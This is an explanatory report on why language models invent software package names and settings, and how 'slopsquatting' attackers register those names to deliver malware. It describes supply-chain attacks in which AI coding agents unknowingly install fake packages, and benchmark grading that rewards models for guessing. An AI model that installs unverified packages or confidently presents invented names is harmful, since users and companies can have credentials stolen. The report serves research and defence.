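# Security tools, settings and software packages that language models invent, and the fakes that exploit them

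## Invented names and the fakes that can stand behind them

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes recommend software that does not exist. They may invent an app, a menu option, a web address or a package of code, usually with a plausible name. Researchers call output that presents something false or nonexistent as real a hallucination. Most invented names lead to nothing, but anyone can claim some of them. If a stranger publishes something under one of these names, the next person who follows the same advice receives whatever the stranger put there.

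People install PyTorch Geometric, a Python library for machine learning on graphs, from a package called torch-geometric, which has 45 versions listed on Socket's *torch-geometric* page. A chatbot asked for the library may instead give the name pytorch-geometric. Somebody released a package under that name on 2 April (PyPI, 2026). On PyPI's *pytorch-geometric* page, the publisher explains that an AI "likely hallucinated this package name" and that the package doesn't contain the library and only prints a large red warning. The publisher doesn't say how often chatbots make this mistake. A person could also make it unaided, because the library is called PyTorch Geometric and its documentation site has those words in its address.

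*My AI told me to pip install a package that doesn't exist*, by Xihe 曦和, describes the same thing from the user's side. Claude recommended a package called huggingface-cli, which installed successfully, but nothing worked. After a long spell of debugging, Xihe looked the package up and found an empty shell that the researcher Bar Lanyado had uploaded as a test. This is one pseudonymous account, but it is easy to believe, because a successful installation gives the user no reason to doubt the name.

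### Packages, registries and app stores

A package is a bundle of reusable code that a programmer installs by name with one command, such as `pip install` for Python or `npm install` for JavaScript. The command fetches the package from a registry, a public store of packages such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. The installer downloads whatever package has that exact name and may run a script from it during installation, but it cannot check whether that is the package the programmer meant.

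Almost anyone can publish a package under an invented name on npm or PyPI. Churilov (2026) points out in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* that publishing on either registry is free and requires only an email address, and that nobody reviews a first upload. Reviewing every new package would be impractical because of the scale, with about 4.2 million names in use on npm and about 857,000 on PyPI.

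*Slopsquatting for the common good*, a thread on the Python community's forum, discusses one attempt at gatekeeping, in which a volunteer registered a whole family of likely names to keep attackers out. One critic replied that every legitimate project wanting such a name would have to ask the volunteer, who would grant each request by hand and might be fooled by a persuasive attacker. Another said that the scheme broke PyPI's rules, and that its administrators could prohibit the names on request.

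PyPI has a rule against squatting. In a message on Python's bug tracker, remi.lapeyre (2020) quotes the policy, under which a project that is empty or has no functionality is invalid and PyPI will remove it. Read literally, the policy also covers the red warning box. But it applies to packages already on the registry, so people can install them before PyPI removes them. Registries also block some names in advance. PyPI keeps a list of prohibited names, and npm refuses names too similar to an existing package's. npm also lets an organization own a prefix under which no outsider can publish.

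Apple and Google review phone apps before listing them in their official stores. Sideloading, which is installing an app from a file or website instead, skips that review. The review helps, but fakes can still get through. Which?'s *App store scams* describes two apps on Apple's App Store whose makers had stolen a legitimate company's identity. Both claimed to be VPNs, tools that hide a user's traffic from the internet provider and from the sites they visit, and both aimed to harvest data.

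Fox News' *Fake ChatGPT apps hijacking your phone without you knowing* describes an app that posed as an OpenAI image generator on Aptoide, an independent Android store. The app displayed a loading screen as if it were drawing a picture, but analysts at the security firm Appknox found that it contacted only advertising and analytics services. Operators of state spyware use similar disguises.

A fake phone app can also match the invented name less exactly than a fake package in a registry. An install command fetches the package with the exact name typed, so an attacker must have registered that name. Someone looking for an app searches for a name and picks from the results, so a lookalike app, one made to pass for a known or plausible product, only needs a name close to the one the chatbot wrote.

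### Four kinds of wrong recommendation

People tend to call every bad software tip a hallucination. Four different errors go under that word, and they call for different remedies.

In the simplest case, the model gives a name that never existed. Durnas's *What is Slopsquatting?* describes how Mackenzie Jackson, a colleague at the security firm Aikido, asked a model to connect a project in Node.js, a platform for running JavaScript, to the database OrientDB. This is feasible but rarely done, no package is an obvious fit, and the model made some up. If nobody has claimed the invented name, the install command returns an error and the user loses a few minutes.

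An outdated instruction differs from an invented one because it was once correct. Users could formerly install PyTorch Geometric through the package installer Conda, but its documentation now warns that Conda packages are no longer available for versions of PyTorch after 2.5.0 and directs readers to pip. If a chatbot still gives the Conda command, readers can find the error by checking the current documentation. Security advice also goes out of date, and in *Learned, Lagged, LLM-splained*, Prakash, Lee and colleagues (2024) found outdated guidance on passwords when they put 900 security questions to the models of that time.

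A chatbot can also recommend a real product that doesn't solve the user's problem. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) tested four chatbots on questions from people whose partners use technology to control them. In eight answers about spyware on a phone, OpenAI's GPT-4o recommended a VPN. A VPN hides traffic from the internet provider, but it does not remove a program already on the phone that is reading the messages. The models tested are now old, but the error still matters because checking whether a product exists would not catch it.

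The reverse error is to call a real product nonexistent. In October 2025, the Standard-Examiner's *How to steer clear of fake AI apps* told readers to distrust any app that promised "the newest GPT-6", because there was no such model. The advice was sound then, but OpenAI has since released GPT-6, and a reader who still follows the column would take the real product for a fake. A language model can make the same error about a product released after its training text ends.

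Researchers who count invented names make this error too. Churilov had five models write code and at first compared the package names in it with lists from 2025. A later check against the live registries showed that 161 of the supposedly invented names belonged to packages that existed before the models mentioned them. Another 54 came from correct code. In Python, the name a program imports can differ from the name of the package that supplies it, and the early count had treated import names as package names.

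*Names Can Hurt* (2026) studied coding models that run on a user's own machine. Its software flagged 179 recommendations as hallucinated, and about half of them were already on PyPI. The paper describes that half as squats or low-quality lookalikes. Some surely are, but its list includes taskgraph, which it attributes to Mozilla, and haystack, whose project now publishes as haystack-ai, so a model that recommends the old name is giving an outdated step. Of the 179 flags, 36 were for a single name, pil, which is close to the import name of Pillow, a well-known imaging library. The finding shows that a recommended name often belongs to an existing package, but not that attackers already control half of the names models invent.

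### Slopsquatting and its older relatives

Slopsquatting is registering a package name because language models tend to invent it. In June 2023, before the term was coined, the security research team Voyager18 published Lanyado's demonstration that ChatGPT would recommend unpublished packages and that an attacker could publish packages under those names.

The word "slopsquatting" came out of a conversation in April 2025 between Seth Larson, who works on security at the Python Software Foundation, and Andrew Nesbitt, who created the package index Ecosyste.ms. They were discussing registries' error logs. Every failed request is a name that somebody tried to install, so the logs would show which invented names were most worth squatting. Nesbitt said this needed a good name, Larson suggested the blend of "AI slop" and "typosquatting", and Nesbitt posted it on the social network Mastodon. The term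 spread within days. Gooding (2025) explained it on Socket's site on 8 April and credited both men, and on 12 April Simon Willison's Weblog quoted Nesbitt's post, which calls slopsquatting "The AI brother of typosquatting".

Nesbitt's definition requires a bad actor. People have since used the term more loosely, as the title of the forum thread about well-meant registrations shows. The looser usage is convenient because an outsider often cannot tell why somebody registered a name.

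Typosquatting, an older, related attack, exploits a person's mistake. The attacker registers a name close to a popular one and waits for somebody to mistype the popular name. In 2017, for example, an attacker published crossenv on npm to catch people who wanted cross-env.

Dependency confusion can install a fake package even when nobody mistypes a name. Many companies keep internal packages in a private registry but let their tools search the public one as well. If an outsider publishes a package with the same name as an internal one, a carelessly configured tool may install the public copy. The researcher Alex Birsan publicized the technique in 2021 by getting his own code into more than 35 companies, including Apple and Microsoft. PyTorch, a machine-learning framework, was attacked this way in December 2022. It distributed a component called torchtriton from its own index, and somebody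 uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI. According to Tech Newsday's *PyTorch users warned of malicious copy in PyPI registry*, PyPI took precedence, so users of PyTorch's test builds received the malicious copy, which uploaded sensitive data from their machines. PyTorch then replaced the component with one called pytorch-triton and registered a dummy package on PyPI to prevent a repeat. Others reserve names in advance, as with the placeholder *bytedance_model_chat* on PyPI.

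In slopsquatting, the model makes the mistake. Root.cz's *Pětina balíčků nabízených AI neexistuje. Útočníci je vytvoří a doplní malwarem* (the Czech title says that a fifth of the packages AI offers do not exist) traces the false assumption to a model that has no reliable live check against the registry and so composes a name from learned patterns. Kumari's *What is AI squatting?* and Trend Micro's *Slopsquatting* also attribute the error to the model rather than the user. The user types the command correctly and the tools work as they should, so careful typing gives no protection. A well-configured private registry gives none either if the installer can still reach the public one.

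Invented names and misspellings of real names are distinct in theory but overlap in practice. Churilov found 104 names that all five models invented, and more than half of the Python ones, 49 of 88, were a single character away from a package that exists. A fake under such a name would catch both people who mistype the real name and people who trust a chatbot's suggestion. On npm, only 5 of 16 were that close. Durnas writes that invented names have nothing to be "similar to" in npm's filter, which is a little too strong but right about most of the npm names in Churilov's set.

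Motive is even harder to establish. Durnas describes unused-imports, a malicious npm package whose name is a shortened form of the genuine eslint-plugin-unused-imports, and concedes that Aikido cannot prove the package's author was counting on language models. A model can also lead someone to a malicious package without inventing a name. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, Google's AI Overview, the generated answer above its search results, suggested @async-mutex/mutex, an existing malicious package that used ordinary typosquatting to imitate async-mutex.

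### From invention to harm

For an invented name to hurt somebody, five things have to happen in order: invention, repetition, registration, delivery and harm. Churilov describes the sequence in six stages from the attacker's side, beginning with the search for names. The five-step version makes it easier to see where the sequence can stop.

An invented name is harmless by itself. A name that one model produces once, for one user, is no use to an attacker, who needs other people to receive it later. Repeated names are therefore more useful to attackers, as are names like Churilov's 104, where one registration could reach users of several companies' models. Registering a name is easy, but someone still has to do it, and that person may be a researcher or a volunteer who posts a red warning box. In one malicious case, a package containing malware later appeared on npm under a name from Churilov's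 study.

An agent, a language model that can act by running commands or downloading files, may now install a fake package with nobody watching, where previously a person pasted the command into a terminal. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* relays an experiment on files that companies put on their websites for AI systems to read. Researchers found 120 such files that pointed to packages or web domains nobody had registered. They registered a handful of the names and published packages that did nothing except contact the researchers' server. The first machine contacted it within an hour. A machine that follows such a file will fetch the package whether a model invented the name or a careless employee wrote it down.

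The harm depends on what the stranger uploaded. Malicious packages commonly search for credentials, such as the keys and tokens that open a company's cloud accounts, and send them to the attacker. Models also invent web domains, called phantom domains, that an attacker can register. The attacker might then use one to host a copy of a login page.

Attackers cannot exploit invented settings this way, because nobody can register a menu option in another company's product. A chatbot may direct someone to a privacy switch that the phone has never had, or to a command flag (an option typed after a command) that the program does not recognize. The damage comes from what the user does next. Some will look for the switch and give up. Others will change a different setting with a similar name, or assume that a protection is on when it does not exist. That last mistake could be worse than a malicious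 download for someone under surveillance by a government or an abusive partner, because they may say things on the phone that they would otherwise have kept off it.

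## Why language models invent names that sound real

A language model writes a package name the way it writes everything else, one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on patterns in its training text. The software running the model picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

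In the earlier request for PyTorch Geometric, both "torch" and "py" are plausible beginnings after `pip install`, because many add-ons for PyTorch start with "torch" and the library's own name starts with "Py". If the first piece is "py", then "torch" is a very likely continuation, and a hyphen and "geometric" follow almost automatically. (The exact pieces differ from model to model.) The result is pytorch-geometric, but the correct name is torch-geometric. If the correct name appeared often in a model's training data, the model will give it a higher probability, but no separate step checks whether the finished name exists. The model cannot reach PyPI's database of packages unless a developer has connected it to a search tool or lets it run commands.

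The result looks legitimate because programmers also name packages by habit. They use lower case, join words with hyphens, put the framework first and add "py" or "python" to one end. These habits make a name plausible, but the real name can't always be predicted from them. The Python package for editing PowerPoint files is python-pptx, but the one for the YAML file format is PyYAML, with no hyphen, and the imaging library Pillow has neither "py" nor "python" in its name.

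*Names Can Hurt* suggests that a package's name reveals little about whether the package is real. Its classifier separates real packages from invented or suspicious ones by ten features, eight of them taken from the name, such as its length and its closeness to a popular package's name. The other two, the number of maintainers and the presence of a GitHub link, carried 82% of the weight. The exact share means little because the data covered only 464 distinct packages, but the name is still the weaker evidence. The tone of the answer doesn't help either. *Package Hallucinations* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model recommends a fabricated package as confidently as a real one.

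### Routes to a wrong name

One way models invent names is by combining two real ones. Durnas gives the example of react-codeshift, whose halves both suit the task, and explains it as a mixture of jscodeshift and react-codemod, two real tools for rewriting code automatically. This explanation is based on the resemblance between the names, because nobody traced the model's calculation. A security researcher has since registered the name react-codeshift.

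Language models can also invent Python package names because import names and package names don't always match. Code that uses the computer-vision library OpenCV begins with `import cv2`, but the package is opencv-python. Every program that uses the library contains the import name, while the package name may appear only in the installation instructions, so the import name is probably far more common in a model's training data. No rule converts one name to the other, and *We Have a Package for You!* (2024) explains that different packages may even contain modules with the same name. The mismatch becomes dangerous when the import name ends up in an install command.

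The same thing can happen with the name of a command. Users ran Hugging Face's command-line tool by typing `huggingface-cli`, but according to Durnas they installed it as `huggingface_hub[cli]`. The name in Xihe's failed installation was therefore a real command used as a package name, which makes the error more understandable than it first appears.

A model can also extend a naming convention too far. On npm, a name such as @babel/core consists of an organization's prefix, called a scope, and the name of a package within it. Programmers install and import @babel/core under the same name. Ember, a framework for building websites, uses the same notation for modules such as @ember/service, but these come inside its main package and can't be installed separately. All five models in Churilov's study treated four of Ember's modules as separate packages. This example is harmless because the Ember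 organization owns the scope.

A model may guess a project's owner instead of its name. An address on the code-hosting site GitHub contains both, and they don't always match. OpenCV is at opencv/opencv, but the web framework Flask is at pallets/flask and the data library pandas is at pandas-dev/pandas. A model without a search tool has no example of the right address for a project newer than its training text, so it can only guess the owner by analogy, perhaps using the project's own name or that of an associated company.

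Models also seem more likely to invent package names when the subject matter is new, though the evidence is not very clear. All 16 models tested on Python in *We Have a Package for You!* invented names more often for questions and packages that were popular in 2023 than for all-time favorites, but for GPT-4 Turbo the gap was only 0.63 percentage points. Churilov gave the same prompts to models released in late 2025 and 2026, whose training text presumably covers 2023 well, and still found a gap. On questions from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, 3.10% of package mentions were invented for the 2023 set and 2.28% for the all-time set. The training cutoff therefore can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps the 2023 prompts also deal with less common packages.

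Some of the package names that models invent for one programming language belong to real packages in another. *The Rise of Slopsquatting* (Gooding, 2025) reports that 8.7% of the invented Python names in the Spracklen team's study were real JavaScript packages. Deleted packages explain far fewer of the names, since only 0.17% matched packages removed from PyPI between 2020 and 2022.

Trade articles don't reliably show how many invented names come by each route. Durnas gives 38% as fusions of real names, 13% as typo variants and 51% as pure fabrications. The figures come from Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, but the researchers didn't use those categories. They measured edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn an invented name into a real one. In Gooding's account, 13% of the names were very close to a real package,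 38% were moderately similar and "nearly half" were dissimilar. Nesbitt (2025), in *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion*, also describes the 38% only as similar to real names. Durnas's 51% is probably a slip, because it brings the total to 102%, while "nearly half" would bring it to about 100%.

The larger problem is that edit distance can't show why a model invented a name. The fusion react-codeshift is five changes away from react-codemod, further than many unrelated short names are from each other. A short import name will be close to some package name by accident. Churilov found that 81 of the 104 names that all five models invented were within two changes of a real package name, and concluded that little can be learned from such a match. There is currently no reliable breakdown of invented names by route.

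### Why a model guesses

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer the most developed theory of why a model doesn't admit that it lacks the right name, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They attribute such answers to two stages of training.

In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to imitate the distribution of a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues compare writing a valid answer with an easier task, which is to look at a finished answer and say whether it is valid. Suppose half the answers in a test are valid and half are random errors. One can use the language model itself as the judge by counting an answer as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. If this judge often goes wrong, the model must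 also produce errors when it writes. Leaving prompts aside, the theorem reads:

error rate ≥ 2 × (rate of misjudged answers) − (number of valid answers ÷ number of possible errors) − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration, the gap between the probability the model puts on the answers it favors and how often such answers occur in the training distribution. Pretraining tends to make δ small. The middle term is also small when there are many possible wrong answers, as with birthdays, where each person has 364 wrong dates.

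The consequence is easiest to see for facts without a pattern, such as birthdays. Einstein's birthday appears in many documents, but another person's may appear only once, in an obituary. Statisticians commonly use the share of facts that occur exactly once to estimate how much the sample has missed. A calibrated model will still produce dates for the missing cases, because the text it imitates contains dates, and nearly all of them will be wrong. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts errors on roughly 20% or more. The exact bound subtracts small corrections, which come to about one percentage point, plus δ, with a billion training examples.

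A rarely used package is like the person in the obituary, because its install command may occur once in the training text or not at all. The form of a name doesn't show whether anyone has published a package under it. I expect the theory to apply at least loosely, but its numbers don't apply to packages, because the theorem about rare facts assumes that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others. Package names follow habits, so a model can sometimes guess an unseen one correctly, and several packages may suit the same task. The paper doesn't test the theory on package names.

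It also assumes that the training text contains no errors. This is a deliberate simplification, and real text should make the problem worse, but it leaves out tutorials with the wrong install command, a likely source of wrong names. Kalai and colleagues mention copied errors as a further factor but do not treat them formally. *Innovation* (2026) explains that an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala has no notion of truth beyond the documents, so it counts a statement as a fact if the document distribution contains it. By that definition, a wrong command that appears in enough tutorials would be a fact even though the installation fails.

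The second stage, post-training, turns the imitator of text into an assistant and could teach it to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare models discourage this. Under the usual grading, a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance both earn zero. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, more than an admission of ignorance. Of the ten prominent benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and one gave partial credit. One of the nine was SWE-bench, which checks whether a model's fix to a program passes the program's tests. A fix that failed because it used an invented package would score the same as any other failure.

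They propose stating a confidence threshold in each question. If the threshold is t, a model loses t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer, so guessing raises its expected score only when its chance of being right exceeds t. At a threshold of 90%, it loses nine points for a mistake. A penalty of about that size seems sensible for install commands, where a wrong answer can do more damage than a missing one.

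The argument about grading is persuasive as an account of incentives but weaker as an account of what happened to any particular model, because the proof concerns an ideal test-taker and the paper reports no experiment in which different grading reduced the guessing. Models do sometimes decline. In Churilov's study, GPT-5.4-mini, running at its lowest reasoning setting, gave no usable code for 31.51% of the prompts, yet the packages it did name were no more reliable than the other models', which suggests that it was not declining in the right cases.

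The wording of the request matters too. *Names Can Hurt* included prompts that asked for "the newest and most capable library" for some purpose, which assumes that one exists. On prompts written to provoke inventions, a small Llama model still had a flagged package after its retry in 40% to 73% of cases, compared with 0% to 10% on routine programming prompts. These are not pure rates of invention, because some of the flagged packages exist, as the previous section explained, but the difference is still large.

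Researchers disagree about whether hallucinations are inevitable. Spracklen and colleagues call them a structural consequence of how language models work and find it hard to imagine eliminating them without a fundamental change. Kalai and colleagues say they are inevitable only in models that have had no training after pretraining. Their counterexample is a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database and otherwise says "I don't know". For package names, Kalai and colleagues have the better case, because a registry is already a database of what exists. But a search tool doesn't remove the incentive to guess when a search finds nothing.

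### Signals of recognition inside the model

Experiments on the inside of language models suggest that a model can contain a sign that it lacks information even when it guesses. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and repeated the work on Meta's Llama 3.1. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, songs and cities. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong.

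They then used sparse autoencoders, a method that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate components, to look for components active on only one of the two groups. Some were active on known entities of all four kinds and others on unknown ones. The "unknown" component was active on the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and on a made-up Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine". The components separated the two groups most clearly in the middle layers of the network.

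To find out whether these components affect the answer, Ferrando and colleagues changed their strength while asking the models 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the "unknown" component in the smaller Gemma model made it decline almost every question, and removing the component's influence made it decline much less often. The unmodified model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but it made up an answer when the researchers strengthened the "known" component. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

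Work on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku found a related mechanism. Components that favor "I can't answer" seem to be active by default in a conversation, and components for familiar people or subjects suppress them. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. His familiar name had apparently suppressed the refusal even though the model lacked the specific fact. When asked the same about a less famous researcher, the model answered that it couldn't name one. Changing the model's answers took unusually strong interventions, so the work probably captured only part of the mechanism.

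Nobody has shown that the same components were at work when Mackenzie Jackson asked a model how to connect Node.js to OrientDB. The case does resemble that of Karpathy and his paper, since both names were familiar and the missing piece was a package that joins them. But in Ferrando's experiments the user supplies a name and the model supplies a fact about it, whereas a model recommending a package is given a task and has to supply the name itself. A signal that depends on reading a complete name could therefore come too late to prevent the mistake.

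That possibility fits a result from Spracklen and colleagues, who showed models package names those models had generated and asked whether each was valid. ChatGPT and DeepSeek recognized their own inventions with about 80% accuracy, so they evidently had some information about which names were real but didn't use it while writing. The test doesn't show where that information is stored, and Ferrando studied different models.

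### Why the same wrong name comes back

Spracklen and colleagues' results suggest that random sampling is a poor explanation for the recurring invented names, which matter most to an attacker. When they repeated prompts that had produced an invented name, 43% of the names came back in all ten repetitions and 39% never did. They do list sampling errors among the causes of hallucinations, and people often describe hallucinations as accidents of sampling.

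If a model has a 50% chance of writing a certain name in answer to a prompt, the chance of getting that name ten times out of ten is about one in a thousand. That chance rises to 60% if the model writes the name 95% of the time, and to 90% if it does so 99% of the time. A name that appears every time is therefore very likely to be the model's most probable answer. The same prompt produces the same probabilities, so if the wrong name has by far the highest one, the random choice between tokens rarely changes the answer. Names that appear only once are more like accidents, drawn from a long list of improbable alternatives.

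The team's *USENIX Package Hallucination Poster* supports this reading. It reports that the invented package was often the most probable token and that the rate of invention stayed the same under different decoding strategies, which are rules for choosing among the candidate tokens. Discarding improbable tokens can prevent errors that come from picking one by chance, but it can't prevent an error when the wrong token is the most probable one. For the same reason, a user who repeats the question to check the answer may get the same wrong name and take the repetition for confirmation.

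### Why different companies' models agree

Agreement between models from different companies is harder to explain, since the models have different probabilities. Churilov suggests two mechanisms for the 104 shared names but has tested neither. The first is that the companies train on much of the same public text, including tutorials and forum posts in which people call a package by its module name or an informal name. The second is that models overextend a naming convention, as with Ember.

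Shared training text is a plausible reason for different models to invent the same names, but it doesn't fully fit the overlap between them. The two Claude models come from the same company, so they probably have more training text in common than most pairs. Yet they shared only 17.6% of their combined invented names, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini shared 34.2%. Differences in post-training may have changed which names each Claude model prefers. Churilov concedes that the study can't distinguish common training text from a convergence in naming habits, and draws no conclusion about whether one company used another's data.

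*Names Can Hurt* provides only weak evidence for agreement between models in the same family. When a small Llama model failed on a prompt, a larger Llama model also failed on it in about 84% of cases. But the larger model received only prompts that the smaller one had failed, and hard prompts would produce much of this result whatever the models had in common. The two models may also have invented different names when they failed on the same prompt.

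The two mechanisms are also hard to separate in practice. Public text includes code that imports @ember/service, so a model that tries to install it may be repeating something it read, applying npm's usual convention, or both. Researchers could make progress by searching the training text of models for which it is public for the wrong install commands. If the commands are common there, correcting the documentation and filtering the training data should help. If they are rare, the models are deriving the names from correct text, and cleaner tutorials won't prevent the errors.

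## How often models name packages that do not exist

Most of the evidence on how often models invent package names comes from two studies, a large one on models from 2023 and 2024 and a 2026 replication on newer models. Their results are easy to misread because there are two ways to count. The rate per mention is the percentage of all package names in a model's answers that are invented. The rate per answer is the percentage of answers that contain at least one invented name. If a model gives ten answers with three package names each, and one of the thirty names is invented, the rate per mention is 3.3% and the rate per answer is 10%.

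The rate per answer is closer to what a user wants to know, while the rate per mention is better for judging how reliable a model is when it names a package. People sometimes confuse the two. Gooding wrote that two CodeLlama models "hallucinated in over a third of outputs", but the figures behind that sentence, 35.71% and 34.57%, are shares of package names and cover only JavaScript. The share of affected outputs could be quite different.

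### The 2024 baseline

Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models, three from OpenAI and 13 open ones such as CodeLlama and Mistral. They ran all 16 on Python and 14 of them on JavaScript too, giving each model 19,200 prompts per language and collecting 576,000 code samples in total. About half the prompts were popular Stack Overflow questions. A Llama 2 model wrote the rest by turning descriptions of popular packages into programming tasks.

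Only 7% of the output contained an install command that named a package. The researchers therefore also asked the model that had written the code which packages the code needed and which would help with the original task. They compared every name with lists of PyPI and npm packages from January 2024. The models had named packages about 2.23 million times, and 440,445 of these mentions, or 19.7%, were of packages missing from the lists. These mentions included 205,474 distinct names, so each invented name came up about twice on average.

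On average, 5.2% of the package mentions by OpenAI's models were of packages that do not exist, compared with 21.7% for the open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate. The paper's full tables put it at 3.59% for Python, 4.00% for JavaScript and 3.76% for the two combined, although the paper gives the Python figure as the overall rate. Every model that the researchers tested on both languages had a higher rate for JavaScript than for Python.

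The repetition test described in the previous section used 500 prompts and covered four models and one language, Python. Of the invented names, 43% came back in all ten reruns, 39% in none, and the other 18% in some. Since 58% came back more than once, only about 3% can have come back exactly once.

Temperature controls how readily a model picks less likely tokens. Raising it from 0 to 1 only slightly increased the rate at which OpenAI's models named nonexistent packages, but at the maximum of 2, the rate reached 31.8% for GPT-3.5 and 8.9% for GPT-4. Most models run at 0.7 to 1 by default, so few ordinary users would see rates this high.

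### The same prompts on five newer models

In April 2026, Churilov gave five newer models the same prompts and collected 199,840 answers. The figures here come from the fourth version of the paper, published in November 2026, which replaces all the numbers in the first three. Articles that give a range of 4.62–6.10%, or 127 names shared by all five models, use numbers from those earlier versions.

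The table shows both of Churilov's rates. The last column is the rate per answer divided by the share of prompts for which the model returned usable code.

| Model | Rate per mention | Rate per answer | Prompts with no usable code | Rate per answer, among prompts that got code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% | 2.37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% | 3.39% |
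| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% | 3.69% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% | 2.71% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% | 3.14% |

Across the five models, about one answer in 38 contained an invented name.

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per mention and the lowest rate per answer. About 859 of its answers to 39,969 prompts, or 2.15%, contained an invented name. But it returned no usable code for 31.51% of the prompts, and an empty answer can't contain a package. For the remaining prompts, about 27,375, the rate is 3.14%, the third highest of the five models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have higher rates because they name more packages, roughly 0.9 and 1.1 per prompt that got code, compared with 0.7 for GPT-5.4-mini.

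The model ranks first on one measure and last on the other, but its rate per mention doesn't differ significantly from those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, and its rate per answer doesn't differ significantly from that of Claude Haiku 4.5.

The adjusted figure may also be a little too high. Churilov calls the missing answers refusals, but the definition of a refusal includes replies of "none". Some Stack Overflow questions don't need code, and in the original study Spracklen and colleagues told the models to reply "None" to those. If some of GPT-5.4-mini's "refusals" were correct "None" replies, they should be counted, and the fairest figure is between 2.15% and 3.14%.

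### Python, JavaScript and the comparison with 2024

All five newer models invented package names more often for Python than for JavaScript, the reverse of the 2024 result. The rates per mention were 4.38–5.95% for Python and 1.67–2.93% for JavaScript. The gap was wider per answer, at 3.85–5.88% for Python and 0.59–1.11% for JavaScript. Churilov suggests that the models have learned npm's fairly uniform naming style better than Python's mixture of styles, which allows more plausible wrong names.

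Different counting methods may explain part of the reversal. Spracklen and colleagues got most of their names by asking the models for lists of packages. Of the 76,313 Python packages they counted for GPT-4 Turbo, only 1,381 came from install commands. Churilov took names from the install commands and import statements in the models' answers. A correct Python import can look like an invention because of the naming mismatch described earlier. Churilov removed the known cases with a public table of about 1,157 import names, but acknowledges that rarer ones are still counted as invented.

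Python is probably still worse than JavaScript after allowing for these leftovers, though perhaps by less than the published figures suggest. For Claude Haiku 4.5, more than half of the remaining Python names counted as invented would have to be correct imports to bring its Python rate down to its JavaScript rate. The table of common import names removed only 189 mentions for that model, and the rarer cases are unlikely to add up to more than twice that number.

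Churilov concludes that the newer models name nonexistent packages about as often as the best commercial models of 2024. That looks right for Python and JavaScript combined, but all five newer models have a higher Python rate than GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59% and a lower JavaScript rate than its 4.00%.

I trust comparisons within each study more than this one between studies. The 2024 method produced nearly four package names per code sample and the 2026 method about 0.7, so the two counted rather different things. Running GPT-4 Turbo's old answers through the newer method would help show how much has changed.

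The gap between the best open and commercial models has narrowed. DeepSeek V3.2, whose weights anyone can download, has a rate within the range of the four commercial models in the table. But it is the only open model there, and it is far larger than the open models in the 2024 study.

### What the live registry checks corrected

For the fourth version, Churilov replaced the outdated package lists mentioned in the first section with lookups in the live registries. Churilov used two separate methods for each registry, repeated the check the next day, and counted a name as absent only if neither method found it on either day.

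A package that existed in November might have been registered after the model invented its name in April, so Churilov also compared each package's date with the time the model wrote its name. The model had named something real only if the package was older. People registered about 1% of the names within six months, and those names still counted as invented.

These checks, together with stricter filtering beforehand, cut the number of distinct invented names from 3,445 to 2,282. The largest group removed was 696 entries, such as file paths and template placeholders, that the software had misidentified as package names. Another 231 broke the registries' naming rules, so nobody could have published a package under them. The rest were the 161 existing packages and 54 import names described in the first section, and 21 names whose status Churilov couldn't determine.

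Although there were only 54 import names, they were the largest correction for every model, because models write the same few imports repeatedly. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the count of invented mentions fell from 1,394 to 1,098, and import names accounted for 189 of the 296 removed. Every model's rate per mention fell by about a fifth.

Churilov also withdrew an explanation for why Claude Haiku 4.5 invents fewer names than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6. Earlier versions of the paper attributed the difference partly to Haiku's use of extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before answering, but neither model had used it. The difference is real and currently unexplained.

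Another counting error is to treat standard library modules as invented packages. Modules such as `os` and `json` come with Python, so a check against PyPI alone can mark them as invented. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, measured the effect of this error on results for eight small open models. With default settings, the hallucination rate for Python was 32.3% with the error and 24.7% after correcting it.

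Churilov looked for standard-library names among the names counted as invented and found none. The 2024 figures may include some, because Spracklen and colleagues describe comparing names only with the lists of registered packages. Djire and colleagues argue that earlier work overstated Python rates by up to 9.4 percentage points. But that is the largest gap in their own experiment, and subtracting it from the 2024 results would make no sense, since GPT-4 Turbo's Python rate was only 3.59%.

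### Names that several models invent

The corrected count of names that all five newer models invented is 104, as given in the first section. The older figure of 127 was wrong even by the method used at the time, which gives 139 on the stored data. Most of the names since removed from the count were correct imports.

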